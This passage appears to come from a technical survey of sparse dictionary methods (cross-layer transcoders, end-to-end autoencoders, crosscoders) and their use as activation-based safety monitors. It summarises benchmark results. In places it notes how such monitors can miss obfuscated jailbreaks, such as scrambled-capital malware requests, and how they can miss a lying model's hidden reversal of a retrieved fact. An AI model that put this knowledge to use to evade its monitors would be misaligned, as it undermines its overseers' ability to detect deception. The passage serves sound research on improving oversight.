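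They also replaced all the feed-forward networks of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million features. The model's most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts. The test is demanding, because errors build up from layer to layer and the prompts excluded tokens that were easy to predict, but the transcoder still leaves a lot unexplained.

An early feature in a cross-layer transcoder needs a separate output vector for every later layer, so training takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU, for 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,800 hours for 5 million features on Gemma 2 9B. They found that with equal compute, cross-layer transcoders did as well as or better than separate transcoders for each layer, because they need fewer features. Separate transcoders are easier to start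 with, and according to Neuronpedia, the first release of the open-source Circuit Tracer library used them.

Unusual inputs are a particular problem for monitoring. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, almost everything on the scrambled words was unexplained error. The model refused, but they couldn't trace the refusal to its source. A monitor based on these features might miss this kind of attack.

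### A reward for skipping steps

Shorter paths are an advantage only if they match the model's computation, and Ameisen and colleagues give an example where they may not. On a prompt asking which country Copenhagen is in, separate transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain of Copenhagen features to features in layer 1, so it did not show the reinforcement.

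In a later one-week project, other researchers argued that the loss favors this kind of shortcut, because letting an already active early feature write to more layers adds little to the penalty. If the feature writes equally to four layers, its joined output vector is only √4 = 2 times as long as the vector for one layer, while four separate features would incur the penalty four times. The tanh makes the added penalty even smaller for a strongly active feature, because it levels off.

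They tested the argument on a small network they built by hand, so they knew every step of its computation. It takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each +1 or −1, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer makes the two comparisons and the second combines them. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output. The real network can't skip the second layer, since removing its neuron there destroys the answer. Transcoders fitted separately to each layer did learn the second step.

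The evidence from language models is weaker. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often used more than three times as many features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders used similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, separate transcoders found a feature in a late layer for lists of present-tense verbs, active where the MIT software licence continues with "sell". Steering this feature changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect in a licence that the researchers had made up. The cross-layer transcoder had no matching feature and made the prediction look like pure memorisation. The true computation is unknown, but the steering result suggests that the missing feature is real.

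One critic replied that an unfaithful explanation matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than +1 and −1. The researchers agreed that this would be useful but answered that two different computations can give the same output on every input. Another reader had trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen 3 with a penalty that adds each layer's length separately, which should remove the discount for writing to many layers. This penalty made little difference to how the active features were spread across layers. That result casts some doubt on the square-root discount as the main cause, though a single active feature may still incur a smaller penalty than several without it.

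The critic's test matters more for a monitor, because a monitor has to work on data unlike its training data. Skipped steps could also hide what the monitor is looking for. The lying models that Yang and colleagues studied seemed to retrieve a fact and then reverse it, and a dictionary that produces the reversed answer directly from early features would not show the reversal.

### Training on the model's output

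An end-to-end autoencoder replaces the reconstruction error with the output loss described earlier, which compares the model's predictions with and without the rebuilt activation:

loss = KL(q̂, q) + λ Σ zᵢ

Braun and colleagues compared this with the standard loss at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. The table shows three autoencoders that increase the model's next-token loss by similar amounts, given in the last column.

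| Training loss | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The standard autoencoder needed more than twice as many active features as the end-to-end one, presumably because it used many of them to represent parts of the activation that hardly affect the output. Training end to end took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but extra compute alone doesn't explain the difference, since giving the standard method a larger dictionary or twice as much data barely improved it.

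With the plain end-to-end loss, though, the rebuilt activations led to similar predictions but very different activations in the layers between the dictionary and the output, so the model may have computed its answer differently. Two training runs with different random seeds also learned quite different features. Many dictionaries can evidently produce the same output, and the loss does not favor the one that matches the model's own computation. Cross-layer transcoders have a related problem, although their loss at least requires them to match every feed-forward output.

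Braun and colleagues largely fixed this by adding a term that compares the activations at every later layer k with the original ones:

β/(L − l) · Σ |ĥ(k) − h(k)|²

Here l is the layer that the autoencoder reads, L is the number of layers, and β is the weight of the term. With this term, the features became consistent between runs, and the errors at later layers were close to those of the standard method. Adding layer-by-layer targets therefore made the global objective more faithful, while the number of active features rose only from 27.5 to 36.8.

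Even the corrected loss may be wrong for some monitors. If a jailbroken model recognizes harm but doesn't act on that recognition, a dictionary trained with the corrected loss is less likely to keep the feature for it. A dictionary trained with the standard loss would keep the feature if it were large enough, whether or not the model used it.

### Dictionary features as monitors

The usual argument for monitoring with features is that a probe trained on a few meaningful inputs should need fewer labels and generalise better than one trained on thousands of raw activations. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested this at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o. They trained an autoencoder with about 512,000 features on activations from 144 billion tokens, taken from one layer three quarters of the way through the model.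 The tasks were to detect harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews.

The method took each feature's highest value over all tokens in the text, kept the 1,000 features whose averages differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to them. This mostly beat an ordinary probe on the last token's activation, except on film reviews with few labels, where the last token probably contains most of the signal and the other tokens add noise.

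The comparison favours the autoencoder because its probe uses every token, while the ordinary probe uses only one. Taking the highest value over tokens didn't help with raw activations, but there are better ways to combine tokens, such as the attention and window methods described earlier. Sparsity also seems to matter little here, since Tillman and Mossing got almost the same results from the features' values before the nonlinear step, which are just weighted sums of the activation. Most of the benefit may therefore come from having a good set of directions along which to take the highest value over tokens.

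When feature probes and ordinary probes scored equally on familiar data, the feature probes did worse under distribution shift in two of four tests. They did worse mainly when Tillman and Mossing trained them on English and tested them on other languages. It worked better to append a question to the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and fit an ordinary probe to the last token. This needed fewer labels and generalised well, but it requires the model to process the passage again. Adding the autoencoder to this method helped little.

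Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader comparison on 113 two-class datasets, using one layer of Gemma 2 9B. They imagined a developer who tries five ordinary kinds of classifier on the activations and picks the one that does best on validation data. They then added feature probes to the options and checked whether the developer's test score improved. This avoids the bias of picking the best of many autoencoders on the test data.

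With up to 1,024 training examples, the developer would have chosen a feature probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Feature probes also did not raise the average score with fewer examples or with unbalanced classes. With wrong labels, which make validation data unreliable, feature probes showed no advantage in a direct comparison with logistic regression. On eight datasets with a shift between training and test data, they often generalised worse.

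These experiments used only the last token, which could explain why Tillman and Mossing got better results. But Kantamneni and colleagues also tried feature probes that used many tokens, and simple methods without an autoencoder did about as well. A developer with labelled data therefore has little reason to use a one-layer dictionary to raise accuracy. It can still help show what a probe has learned. For example, removing features that a language model classified as irrelevant raised AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another.

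Demou and colleagues tested whether features from several layers classify better than features from one. They measured how well features identified occupations, news topics, human languages, programming languages, and the sentiment and product category of reviews. The table shows the average F1 score, multiplied by 100. "Shared weights" is their crosscoder built from shared matrices, and "hidden layers" means they also hid random layers from it during training.

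| Model | Separate autoencoders | Standard crosscoder | Shared weights | Shared weights and hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The standard crosscoder did much worse than separate autoencoders on three of the four models, so a global objective alone didn't help. Sharing weights raised the scores well above both, but on Pythia-410M the features of this version depended on only about two layers. Hiding layers doubled that number but lowered the score by 6 points, and scores fell on the other models too. The improvement therefore probably comes from the constraint on the weights, not from features that draw on more layers.

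Each result comes from a single training run, and none of the six tasks concerns safety. The averages also compare dictionaries only with one another. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, ordinary probes matched or beat one-layer dictionaries, so a cross-layer dictionary would have to beat a well-tuned probe on the same layers and tokens to justify its extra training for a monitor.
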